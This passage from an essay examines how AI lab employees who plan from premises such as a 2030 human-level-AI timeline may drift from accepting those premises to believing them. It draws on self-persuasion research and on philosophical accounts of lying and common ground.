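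The letter's wording makes it hard to tell what its signers believe. The full text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, begins its case with the leading AI companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. An engineer who privately thought this was decades away could sign that sentence, because it reports her employer's view, not hers. The signers do say for themselves that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it, but they conclude only that society "may need" the option to buy time.

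Signing was hardly an act of dissent either, since Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language. Some employees may have signed partly because their bosses had. The 267 people who signed anonymously could not have done it to impress anyone, so their signatures are slightly better evidence of conviction.

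Mowshowitz thinks the letter shows that many lab employees expect automated research to speed up soon and "are terrified of what might happen next". He also reports that Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and calculated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed, or roughly 4% of the three together. The other 96% may have disagreed, been too busy, or not heard about it in time. More than a thousand people is "many", but we can't tell from these figures what the typical employee thinks.

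The signers' 70 comments are more useful than their signatures. Some sound afraid. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely. As The Decoder observes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, signing did not mean agreement. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if handled carelessly.

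Several comments also bear on the surprise test. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI's abilities at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a Google colleague with a decade in the field, said progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic found things moving much faster than he had expected even a year earlier. If their teams had been planning for progress this fast, the three were working from a premise they did not fully believe. But their teams may have planned for slower progress too. The three were also recalling their expectations after the event, whereas sealed forecasts from 2025 would have settled the matter.

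Many of the letter's signers took another premise for granted, that no company can usefully slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "We can't do this unless everyone does." Both state this flatly, and nothing suggests that they doubt it. But by asking governments for a way to slow everyone down, they treat the race as something that people could end. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely by adding to the race. He still worked there when he wrote this, apparently without believing that Google's presence at the frontier made the world safer.

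### Keeping a distance and feigning agreement

Research on other workplaces gives reasons to doubt that loyal conduct, or even loyal speech, shows belief. For *Engineering Culture* (1992), Gideon Kunda observed engineers at a large American technology company, which he called "Tech". Its managers used speeches, workshops and slogans to try to make employees identify with the company. Many engineers worked very long hours and could recite the official culture fluently, but they also joked about it and discussed it with detachment, as if they were studying it. Some seemed to embrace the culture in one setting and distance themselves from it in another.

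Staff at an AI lab who joke about the official strategy may still believe it. Kunda's engineers were ironic but also committed to their work. Irony does at least show that a person can still see the official view as an official view. Judith has this awareness when she remembers that 2030 is only the roadmap's date.

Patricia Hewlin studies employees who pretend to share their organization's values, which she calls creating "facades of conformity". In *Wearing the Cloak* (2009), she found that employees pretended more when they felt they had little say in workplace decisions. Those who pretended more were also more emotionally exhausted and more inclined to leave. She studied values rather than factual premises and relied on self-reports, but the finding suggests that a lab is more likely to learn what its staff think if it lets them question the roadmap.

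Judith doesn't have to pretend to believe the date, because her teammates know it is only an assumption. Employees who do pretend to agree with their leaders could hide their fear if the leaders are optimistic, or exaggerate it if the leaders are worried. Marks says that senior people at AI developers are the most worried, so an ambitious junior researcher there who thinks the danger is small has some reason to sound more frightened than he is.

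### Who joins and who stays

Even if most of a lab's staff believe its risk premises, the lab may not have convinced them, because a company that advertises its concern about AI will attract people who already share it. Hubinger and Carlsmith were both worried about AI before they joined Anthropic. Hubinger and his co-authors first described the danger from long-term goals in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at his previous employer, much of it studying whether AI would arrive soon and how dangerous it would be.

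Departures have a similar effect. Suppose that 100 people join a lab, that half of them believe it does good by being at the frontier, and that nobody changes their mind. If 5% of the believers and 20% of the doubters leave each year, about 43 believers and 26 doubters remain after three years, and the share of believers rises from 50% to 63%. Someone who surveyed the staff at the start and end might think the lab had persuaded people, when doubters had only left at a higher rate. Coxon's resignation slightly changed Anthropic's average opinion in the same way.

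Surveys of the wider field, like the 2026 letter, cannot separate belief from acceptance. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways that AI could cause such a disaster, so the higher figure shows that the wording affected the answers. The respondents were also researchers in general, not the staff of frontier labs. The survey measured their credence in a disaster, but not what their employers planned from or whether they would have planned differently.

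A better study would question people before they started work. An independent group could ask everyone a lab offered a job for a private estimate of the chance that each of the lab's main premises is true. It would repeat the questions every year, including to people who had turned the job down or since left. It would also ask employees which premises their teams planned from and whether they would choose the same ones if the decision were theirs. Judith would give the premise a 25% chance, say that her team plans from 2030, and probably say that she would not choose that premise herself. Her answers would show that she accepts the premise without believing it.

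If new recruits already gave the same estimates as people who had been at the lab for years, the most likely explanation would be selection. Suppose instead that recruits and people who had turned the job down both first gave estimates of 30%, and that two years later the recruits said 50% and the others said 40%. Both groups had read the same public news, which could explain a rise of 10 points. The recruits' other 10 points would have to come from something about working at the lab. That could be good evidence, since staff see unreleased models, or it could be the effect of working from the premise every day. To find out which, researchers could check whether employees' private estimates move when the lab changes a premise for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as choosing a new date to fit a budget.

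Carlsmith completed the first half of such a record when he published his estimate of the danger and his doubts about Anthropic before his first day. If he answers the same questions again after a few years of working there, readers can see which of his views have changed and judge whether he gives good reasons for the change.

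## How does an accepted premise become a belief?

Suppose that two years after joining her team, Judith thinks the 2030 premise is 60% likely, up from 25%. If new evidence explains the whole rise, she has learned something. Any part it doesn't explain is drift, a shift from accepting a premise towards believing it without new reason to think it true. Most of the relevant research is on debaters, law students and lawyers. Researchers can randomly assign debaters and students to a side and then see whether their opinions shift towards that side.

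### The effort of accepting

Soter describes acceptance as hard work. To accept something she doesn't believe, a person has to notice each time her own belief is about to affect her thinking, stop it, and reason from the accepted premise instead. Accepting that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch is fairly easy, because it affects only a few choices, such as when to arrive. But a parent who believes his child is lying about something serious, and decides to accept what she says, has to set his belief aside in many different situations.

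Soter compares accepting a premise that contradicts one's beliefs to hiding an emotion. Someone who warmly thanks a friend for a disgusting meal is still disgusted, and has changed only how the disgust affects their behavior. Psychologists have found that suppressing emotional responses takes mental effort and makes people worse at other demanding tasks. Soter argues that accepting such a premise uses the same mental processes and has similar effects. Her evidence is about emotions, so this is an argument by analogy, though a plausible one.

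If she is right, distracted people will slip and rely on their own beliefs by mistake. Suppose that late on a Friday a colleague asks Judith about a project that would pay off in 2034, and she tells him to go ahead before she remembers the roadmap. This slip takes her back to 25%, which is the opposite of drift, so the difficulty of acceptance can't explain on its own how she got to 60%.

But it may give her a motive to change her mind. Soter notes that habitually suppressing emotions is associated with stress and low mood, and that people do better in the long run if they learn to see the situation differently. She suggests that someone who has to accept a premise for years, in many settings, may similarly find it easier to make herself believe it, by looking for new evidence or reinterpreting the old.

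Judith's office makes acceptance easier for her than it is for the parent. The roadmap already contains the date, and her colleagues would question any project that ignored it, so she has less to monitor. This reduces the strain, which had also reminded her that she disagreed.

### Arguing for an assigned side

People who have to argue for a position tend to become more convinced of it, even if they didn't choose it. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele tested this on 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. In each round, the organizers announced a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, and randomly assigned teams to argue for or against it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do research. Just before the debate, they estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, where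 each statement would help one side if true. They also estimated the chance that the side supporting the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. The researchers left out each debater's own room so that confidence in their own skill would not affect the answer. Accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize.

At the start of the tournament, the debaters who would later argue for and against each motion had the same factual beliefs on average. After the 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 on which side would win. An hour of debate didn't close the gaps, which were then about 5 and 8 points. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap on the facts was still about 80% of what it had been after the debates. The debaters' values changed less. When they divided money between charities, their side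 made no clear difference before the debate and a small one afterwards.

The debaters knew that the organizers had assigned the sides at random, so they couldn't take the assignment as a sign that their side was right. Part of the explanation is that they looked harder for arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for this. On average they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this uneven search accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence.

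Judith does something similar when she writes memos that reason from the 2030 date, or explains it to visitors. But the experiment suggests only a small change in her credence. The 7 points were the gap between two groups that had moved about equally in opposite directions. If arguing for the date moved Judith by half of that, she would go from 25% to about 28.5%. To explain a rise to 60%, the effect would have to build up over many memos, and a two-day tournament can't show whether it does.

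*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) provides a little evidence on this. Spamann had 391 students at two leading American law schools act out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading, with randomly assigned roles. More than half of those representing the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those representing the defendant. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. In one semester, Spamann assigned the roles five days ahead, and the difference between the two sides was smaller. He didn't randomize the timing, and the students in that semester also had more to read, so the comparison is weak, but it doesn't support the idea that the bias grows with time.

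The bias also doesn't seem to wear off with familiarity. Spamann cites a study by Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin, who found it in students at the end of a moot court competition, after they had typically spent more than 30 hours on it. If these results apply to AI labs, a new employee may move towards the official premise in her first week and then stay roughly where she is. A steady rise in her confidence from 25% to 60% over two years would need a further explanation.

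People can acquire the bias without making speeches. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), business students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a dispute over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages and predicted what a judge had awarded the plaintiff, with a reward for accuracy. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among pairs given no special instructions, the plaintiffs predicted on average $21,783 more than the defendants.

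The order in which people learn things also matters. In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues told some participants which side they were on before they read about the case, and others only afterwards. Those who knew from the start disagreed more about what the judge would award. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and got largely similar results, though Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effect on predictions was smaller, at 0.39 standard deviations instead of 0.93. So part of the bias seems to enter while people read. An employee who first studies the case for short timelines after joining a team that relies on them is in a similar position to the participants who knew their side from the start.

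### Does expertise or money protect people?

AI lab staff know far more about AI than a debater knows about a motion announced 15 minutes earlier. Schwardmann and colleagues found that more experienced debaters were less biased about facts, with a gap of about 4 points between the two sides, compared with 10 among the other debaters. But the experienced debaters were just as biased about which side would win. This suggests that Judith's expertise may protect her judgement of a particular test result better than her overall impression of how strong the case for 2030 is.

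Even lawyers, who are supposed to be able to argue for a client without being taken in, can come to believe what they argue. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people. An incentive to argue for someone was enough to change what people believed about character, guilt and punishment. This happened even to professional lawyers and to people who were paid to form true beliefs, and it changed beliefs that are normally very stable.

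Lawyers also misjudge their real cases. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with cases set for trial to name a minimum goal and estimate their chance of reaching it. Those who were 86–100% confident reached it only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Years of experience made no measurable difference (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2025). Spamann points out that lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so this study can't show that representing a client caused their optimism. The same doubt applies to AI researchers, who also choose their employers.

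Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to help much. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize from €5 to €50 for some questions, without any clear effect. This is a weaker test than the tenfold increase suggests, because even with the larger prize the bias cost a debater only about €2 on average. But Judith has less reason than the debaters to be accurate, since her employer doesn't pay her for a good private forecast. She may even benefit from believing the premise. Debaters whose opinions suited their assigned side got slightly higher marks from the judges, though the evidence is suggestive. If managers similarly prefer people who speak with conviction, believers will have an advantage over people who merely accept the premise.

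Schwardmann and colleagues also mention two groups of professionals with far more at stake. Some financial advisers invest their own savings in the poorly performing funds they earn commission for selling. Around the financial crisis of 2007–08, mortgage companies' sales staff did worse with their own property investments than people outside the industry. Both groups seem to have believed what they told customers. Perhaps selling convinced them, or perhaps people who already liked the product were more likely to take the job. Either way, risking a lot of their own money didn't correct the mistake.

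### Justifying what one has already done

A person may also come to believe a premise because acting on it without believing it would be uncomfortable. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students a tedious task, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Schwardmann and colleagues compare these students' later ratings of the task with those of unpaid students, on a scale from −5 to 5. The students paid $20 rated the task 0.4 points higher than the unpaid group, and those paid $1 rated it 1.8 points higher. Each comparison involved only 40 people.

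Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with each other or with one's conduct. A student who got $20 could tell himself he had lied for the money. A student who got $1 had no such excuse, so he reduced the discomfort by deciding the task had been quite interesting. If this is right, high pay might protect lab employees from drifting into belief, because it gives them a reason for their work that doesn't depend on the premise. The people most at risk would be those who could easily have earned as much elsewhere.

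A much larger study casts doubt on this explanation. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported testing a later version of the method on 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenters had stressed that they were free to refuse. Others wrote one without being given a choice. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group would change their minds more, since they couldn't blame the experimenters for what they wrote, but the groups did not differ significantly. Participants who argued against their own opinion still ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral.

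The test leaves open whether stronger forms of dissonance exist. Someone who has moved to a new city for a job at an AI lab, and defended the decision to her friends, has much more to justify than someone who has written an essay for a psychologist. But a result from 20 students who were paid a dollar isn't enough to conclude that dissonance will lead her to believe the lab's assumptions. The part of the result that held up is that people move towards a position they have argued for in writing. This also fits the debating study and can be explained without any discomfort.

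### Hearing it again

People are more inclined to believe a statement they have encountered before. In a 1977 study by Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino, students attended three sessions, two weeks apart, and rated how likely plausible statements were to be true. Ratings rose for statements that appeared in every session, but not for new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

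Later researchers have replicated the effect many times, but it is modest. Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr (2021) found that 567 people gave repeated statements an average rating of 4.52 on a seven-point scale, against 4.14 for new ones. The difference shrank as the delay between sessions grew from minutes to a month. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement, such as that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots, made it more believable even to people who knew the right answer.

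These participants were judging trivia they had no reason to think about. Judith has considered the 2030 date carefully and reached her own estimate, so a few repetitions should matter less to her. But she hears the date every week, so the effect has no time to fade. She also hears it in sentences that discourage her from evaluating it. In "since AI will match human researchers by 2030, we should finish this by March", only the March deadline is open for discussion. Adding "the roadmap assumes" would remind her each time that the 2030 date is an assumption.

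### Evidence from inside the premise

The causes described so far would lead Judith to misjudge the evidence she has, but acceptance can also change which evidence she gets. Soter observes that a person who accepts a premise for a long time will pay attention to different things, and may end up with different beliefs without trying to change them.

Suppose ten pieces of evidence about the 2030 date appear over two years. Five each double the odds that the premise is true, and the other five each halve them. Someone who saw all ten would finish where she started. Judith starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Her team builds tools for the AI it expects, so it notices all five encouraging results. It misses two of the discouraging ones because they come from the kind of slow, unglamorous research it stopped following when it dropped the six-year study. Judith therefore sees five results in favour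 and three against. Their net effect is to double her odds twice, to 4 to 3, which raises her credence to 57%.

Judith correctly weighed everything she saw. Her only mistake was to treat it as a fair sample, much as the debaters did when they counted the arguments they had found for their own side. This mistake takes her to almost 60%, while an effect the size of the debaters' would have moved her by only a few points. The numbers are invented, but selective evidence can plausibly have a larger effect than self-persuasion, because it can accumulate for as long as the team's search stays one-sided.

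How well this example applies to a real lab depends on how people there spend their time. A researcher who tests whether current methods are reaching their limits will see plenty of evidence against rapid progress, even if her employer plans for it. The risk is greater for someone whose projects all assume the premise. If she builds a system to supervise AI researchers that don't exist yet, nearly everything she learns will be about how to supervise them, which isn't evidence of whether they are coming. But she may find them easier to imagine and mistake that for their being more likely.

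### When there is no other setting

Bratman ties acceptance to a context, so Judith can use the 2030 assumption at work and her own credence when she chooses a mortgage or advises her nephew. This separation is harder to maintain if her job takes up most of her waking hours, her friends and partner work at the same lab, and they discuss the roadmap over dinner.

Soter's account suggests that accepting a premise in more settings takes more effort, which gives Judith a stronger motive to give in and believe it, and also leaves her fewer occasions to use her own estimate. She reasons from the 2030 premise at her desk, at dinner and on holiday with colleagues. Nobody asks for her own estimate, though she would still say 25% if they did.

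At some point it becomes unclear whether Judith still holds her old belief. If she now reasons from the date, acts on it and affirms it in every setting, she lacks only two of Alston's signs of belief: a sense that the date is correct, and surprise if it turns out to be wrong. She might pass from acceptance to belief in this way without changing her mind at any particular moment.

This is the least tested of the causes, though the debating competitions give it some indirect support. Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters differed by about 4.6 points on the facts before the debates and by 1.4 afterwards. Hearing the other side seems to have brought them closer. But the gap between the assigned sides hardly narrowed. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this was because debaters spent the hour defending their assigned side, while many were arguing against their own politics. If so, a bias fades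 when people stop rehearsing it, and someone who never leaves the setting where she accepts the premise has no chance to stop.

### Drift or learning?

People at AI labs also have good reasons to change their minds, since they see unreleased models, failed experiments and their colleagues' progress. An outsider who noticed everyone at Judith's lab becoming more confident about 2030 would be wrong to assume they had talked themselves into it.

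Judith can separate the two by asking how strong the new evidence would have to be. A rise from 25% to 60% takes the odds from 1:3 to 3:2, a factor of 4.5. To justify it, she must have seen something 4.5 times as likely if AI will match human researchers by 2030 as if it won't. If she saw an unreleased model complete a month-long research project, and thinks this was three times as likely if the premise is true, that would justify a rise to 50%. If nothing else she has learned bears on the date, the remaining 10 points are probably drift.

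The method depends on her estimate of the factor, and she might inflate it to justify what she now believes. To check, she could imagine that a rival lab had announced the same result as proof of a premise she rejects, and ask whether she would still judge the result three times more likely if that premise were true than if it were false. She could also describe the result, as far as confidentiality allows, to a well-informed friend who works elsewhere and see how much it changes his mind.

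Judith has more reason to suspect that working at the lab has changed her beliefs if her confidence rises on questions about which she has learned nothing. Her unreleased model is evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but it is little evidence about whether a cautious lab at the frontier makes the world safer. Suppose that when she joined, she thought the timing premise was 25% likely to be true and the frontier premise 40%, and that she now puts both at 60%. The experiments could explain the first increase, but the second looks more like the effect of working there, unless she can point to something relevant, such as a competitor that copied one of her lab's safety measures.

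The pattern of Judith's changes in confidence is also informative. Someone who updates well can't expect to become more confident, because if she did, she should be more confident already. If she starts at 25%, her chance of ever reaching 60% should be at most 25 ÷ 60, or about 42%. If it were 50%, her expected future credence would be at least 0.5 × 60% = 30%, even if it fell to zero in every other case. A single large rise is therefore not suspicious. But suppose Judith joined with doubts about ten unrelated premises her lab relies on, and has since become more confident in nine. Unless she was too sceptical to begin with, honest learning would probably have lowered more of her estimates.

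Judith might still be able to summarize the case against the premise very well, explaining why progress could be slower, but no longer give those reasons their proper weight. After an hour of debate, the online debaters could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8 beforehand, yet the gap between the two sides did not close.

Some cases will stay unclear, because drift affects how people interpret real evidence. The same demonstration might strike a sceptical newcomer as a clever trick and a two-year veteran as a sign that 2030 is realistic. The veteran may be right, since he has seen many such demonstrations and knows which ones led to something. But he may also have spent two years reading every demonstration as progress towards the date in the roadmap. A written record of what he expected each time would help to show which explanation is right.

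### What helps

Warning people about the bias has little effect. Babcock and colleagues report that negotiators who had been told about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Spamann reminded a random half of his students in two semesters that they had been acting as advocates, and asked for their opinion as a "neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect. The judges at the online debating competitions predicted the debaters' bias quite well, so the bias persists even though the debating community seems to know about it.

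Asking people to look for specific weaknesses in their own side works better, at least in experiments. In the motorcycle case, Babcock and colleagues divided 98 business students into 49 pairs. They told both students in 23 of the pairs that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then had them list the weaknesses in theirs before predicting the award. The plaintiff's and defendant's predictions differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. These pairs also spent about half as much on legal fees, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

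The students may have had extra help. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, quote a longer version of the instructions, which also said that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Anyone who read this could have adjusted their guess without thinking about the weaknesses. Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they feared was too suggestive and tried the exercise on 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side or the other. The exercise still reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, even among students with a strong dislike of ambiguity, who were more biased to begin with. It did not reduce the bias in what they considered a fair settlement.

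This difference matters for AI labs. The 2030 date is a prediction, so listing the weaknesses in the case for it might well help Judith. Whether her lab should be at the frontier depends partly on a prediction about what competitors would do and partly on a judgement about which risks are acceptable. The exercise may correct her view of the competitors without changing her judgement about the risks.

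The remedy failed when Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tested it on practising lawyers. They asked the lawyers for reasons why they might not achieve their goals in their real cases, but the lawyers' forecasts became no more accurate. The researchers suggested that people may resist such exercises when they are more deeply invested in the outcome. Judith's job, shares and friendships make her more like these lawyers than like a student with a grade at stake. Listing weaknesses may therefore not make an employee impartial, but it takes only a few minutes and may remind her of something she had stopped considering.

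The best time to act is probably before the bias begins. Participants who read about the accident before learning which side they were on disagreed less about the award, which suggests that people should study the arguments about AI before they accept a job that depends on them. Someone with an offer from a lab could spend a weekend on the strongest arguments for and against each of its main premises. She could then write down how likely she thinks each premise is, why, and what she would expect to see within two years if it were true or false. She should date the record and give a copy to a friend outside the industry, so that she can't later misremember what she thought.

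None of these researchers tested a private forecast as a remedy. The forecast won't stop Judith from drifting, but it lets her notice that she has. Without it, Judith at 60% might misremember starting at 45%, and the smaller rise would seem to need less explanation. The record should include premises she doesn't expect to learn anything about, because a change in her confidence in those will be the easiest to interpret. After she starts work, she can add a line whenever she sees something that changes her mind, with a rough estimate of how much it should count. She can also look for evidence where her team doesn't, such as in the research it stopped following when it adopted the roadmap.

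She will need some part of her life where people don't take the premise for granted. A monthly dinner with friends who doubt it would give her a reason to return to her own estimate, and they might notice a change in how she talks before she does. Confidential work makes this harder, but most of the arguments about timelines are public, and she can discuss those without revealing anything.

If the record shows a rise she can't explain, she doesn't have to go back to 25%. Her first estimate may have been too low, and her colleagues may have given her good evidence that she can no longer identify. But she shouldn't give the unexplained part much weight. If what she has seen justifies 50% and she feels 60% confident, she should say 50% when the team next reviews the date, and tell her colleagues what the estimate is based on.

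## Is it a lie to assert a premise one accepts but does not believe?

When visitors ask Judith's team what it is working on, everyone answers, "Human-level AI is coming by 2030, and we're getting ready for it." They mean AI that matches human researchers. Judith, in her first months there, gives the prediction a 25% chance of being true. Her colleague Tom has read the arguments on both sides and can't decide. Ingrid, another colleague, puts the chance at 80% but knows that nobody has proved it. All three accept the premise, since they plan their work from it.

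### What counts as a lie

Philosophers usually say that to lie, a person has to assert something she believes is false. On the traditional view, she must also intend to deceive her listener, but many philosophers have dropped that condition. In an example from Krstic (2021), Pinocchio tells the police something he believes is false, but he is trying to help and doesn't mean to mislead them about anything. If this is a lie, people can lie without meaning to deceive. Judith gains nothing if the visitors believe her and is only giving the team's usual answer, so on the traditional view she could deny that she is lying, even though she can foresee what they will believe.

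Judith could also point out that she is only 75% sure the premise is false, which may not amount to believing it is false. Thomas Carson's 2006 definition of lying covers her case because it includes statements the speaker believes are probably false. That seems right. Otherwise a car dealer who thought an engine would probably fail within a month could say "It'll run for years" without lying.

Tom doesn't think the premise is false, or even probably false, and Ingrid thinks it is probably true, so neither of them lies by the usual definition. Carson offers an alternative version that requires only that the speaker not believe what she says. By that version Tom would be lying, but Ingrid would not be if her 80% confidence is enough for belief.

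A speaker who isn't lying can still mislead. Suppose a visitor hears the flat statement and concludes that the speaker is about 90% sure. He overestimates Ingrid's confidence by 10 percentage points, Tom's by 40 and Judith's by 65. If he is deciding whether to start a six-year training course, the difference between 90% and Tom's actual 50% could easily change his mind.

Some people who repeat a premise have no opinion about it because they don't understand it. Engel imagines someone reading an expert's book on Taoism who finds a sentence full of Chinese terms she doesn't know. She trusts the author, so she believes the sentence is true, but she can't believe what it says. A new press officer who repeats a claim about "recursive self-improvement" may be in the same position. If so, she isn't lying, but a journalist would be wrong to treat her confidence as a second opinion, because she is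 only passing on someone else's.

### What a speaker vouches for

G. E. Moore noticed that it is very odd to say "It is raining and I don't believe it", although both halves could be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this was because a speaker in some sense implies that she believes what she asserts. Chan, in *Belief, Assertion and Moore's Paradox*, uses the name "belief account of assertion" for the similar view that someone who asserts something must present himself as believing it. If this account is right, Judith and Tom are both insincere with the visitors, because they present themselves as having a belief they lack, and Tom's case shows that a person can be insincere without lying.

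But sentences like Moore's are not always odd. Park, in *On the Relationship between Speech Acts and Psychological States*, imagines that Galileo, to escape prison, tells a court that the earth is at rest, then says to his students, "But I don't believe the earth is at rest." The students know why he said both things, so they aren't puzzled. A beggar who has just walked in and knows nothing about the trial is baffled. Park's explanation is that people assume others believe what they say unless they have a reason to think otherwise.

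Judith's teammates are like the students. If she told them "Human-level AI is coming by 2030, though I don't believe it myself", they would understand that the first half came from the roadmap and the second half was her own opinion. The visitors, like the beggar, would take the first half as her opinion too, and would ask her to explain.

Timothy Williamson sets a higher standard, that a person may assert only what she knows. One argument for it is that it seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that her lottery ticket has lost when the only evidence is that the odds were a million to one, even though the speaker is almost certain. By this standard Ingrid and a colleague who is 99% sure both speak improperly, since neither can know in 2026 what AI will do by 2030. But breaking Williamson's rule is not the same as lying. People also often make flat predictions about the weather or a football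 match, and listeners usually understand them as opinions. A visitor may not hear a prediction about AI that way when it comes from a researcher who has seen unreleased systems.

These accounts assume that assertions express belief or something stronger. Cohen questions this in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, where he asks whether people should presume that a statement expresses what the speaker believes or what the speaker accepts. If they should presume acceptance, all three colleagues would be sincere. But the reasonable presumption depends on the speaker and the setting. Jurors who hear a defence lawyer say "My client was at home that night" know it is her job to argue this, so they don't take it as her private opinion. The visitors have no such reason to doubt that Judith believes what she tells them.

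Judith can't use the definition of sincerity in Patrick Maher's *Betting on Theories* (1993) to prove that she is sincere. Maher says that an assertion is sincere if the speaker intended it to express something she accepts. But he uses "acceptance" for whatever mental state sincere assertions express, and he admits that he can't define sincerity without referring to acceptance. Planning from a premise therefore doesn't show that Judith accepts it in his sense.

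Schiller (2025), in *Directing Thought*, proposes an account that fits a workplace better. He suggests that assertion in conversation serves to signal that others can rely on the speaker to act as though something is true, and to make those others reliable in the same way. Judith's teammates can rely on her in this sense, since she did give up the six-year study. But the account creates a new difficulty with visitors. If she is in effect telling them to act as though human-level AI will arrive by 2030, she is giving advice that she wouldn't follow outside work. She acts on the premise because her team has to coordinate, a reason that doesn't apply to visitors.

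### Common ground

Robert Stalnaker's account of common ground explains more precisely why the audience matters. Common ground is what people in a conversation take for granted as shared background. In the simplest conversations, it consists of shared beliefs that everyone knows are shared. But people also simplify or assume things for the sake of argument, so Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines it in terms of acceptance. A proposition is common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on.

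He gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows the man is drinking Perrier, but the drink doesn't matter, so he goes along with the description rather than correct her. Even if they both know it is Perrier, and each knows that the other knows, they can still use the false description to exchange true information about the man.

In a planning meeting, the 2030 date can work like the martini. If Judith says "Human-level AI is coming by 2030, so the tool has to be ready by March", her teammates learn something about the tool. They don't learn anything about her view of AI, and they don't think they have.

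Two people can both know something without its being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred to say she will be in town tomorrow, then separately emails Barney the same thing. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. Similarly, suppose a visitor has read somewhere that 2030 is only the team's planning date, but Judith doesn't know he has. He will interpret her correctly, but only by luck, so she can't defend herself by saying she expected him to.

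She could easily fix this by starting her talk with "Our team works on the assumption that human-level AI will arrive by 2030." Everyone would know that everyone else had heard it, so she could speak as if the assumption were true for the next half hour. If she doesn't say this, her listeners will probably think she is stating a belief. In his later work, Stalnaker calls belief the "default" setting for acceptance in conversation, meaning that people treat what they accept as something they also believe unless there is a reason not to.

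Andreas Stokke built a definition of lying on this account. A person lies if she says something she believes is false and thereby proposes that it become common ground. Judith is lying by this definition because she says the date is coming, proposes that the visitors treat it as settled, and thinks it is false (or probably false, with Carson's amendment). She could claim that she was only inviting the visitors to accept the date, but she would still be lying, because common ground requires only acceptance and the definition doesn't depend on whether she wants them to believe her. As Keiser (2019) points out, lying on this approach doesn't require an intention to deceive.

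In the planning meeting, by contrast, the date is already common ground. Judith proposes nothing new when she repeats it, so by Stokke's definition she isn't lying. This verdict is right, but repetition alone can't be the reason. Suppose a man has told his wife that he worked late on Tuesday, and she believes him. When he says it again on Friday, it is already common ground between them, yet he seems to be lying a second time. Judith isn't lying because her teammates accept the date as an assumption, and everyone knows they do, whereas the wife accepts the story because she thinks it is true.

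The excuse also stops applying when the team reopens the question. If the managers call a meeting to review the date and Judith says "Human-level AI is coming by 2030", she is proposing that they treat the date as settled again. Her colleagues will take this as her considered view, because they asked for her considered view.

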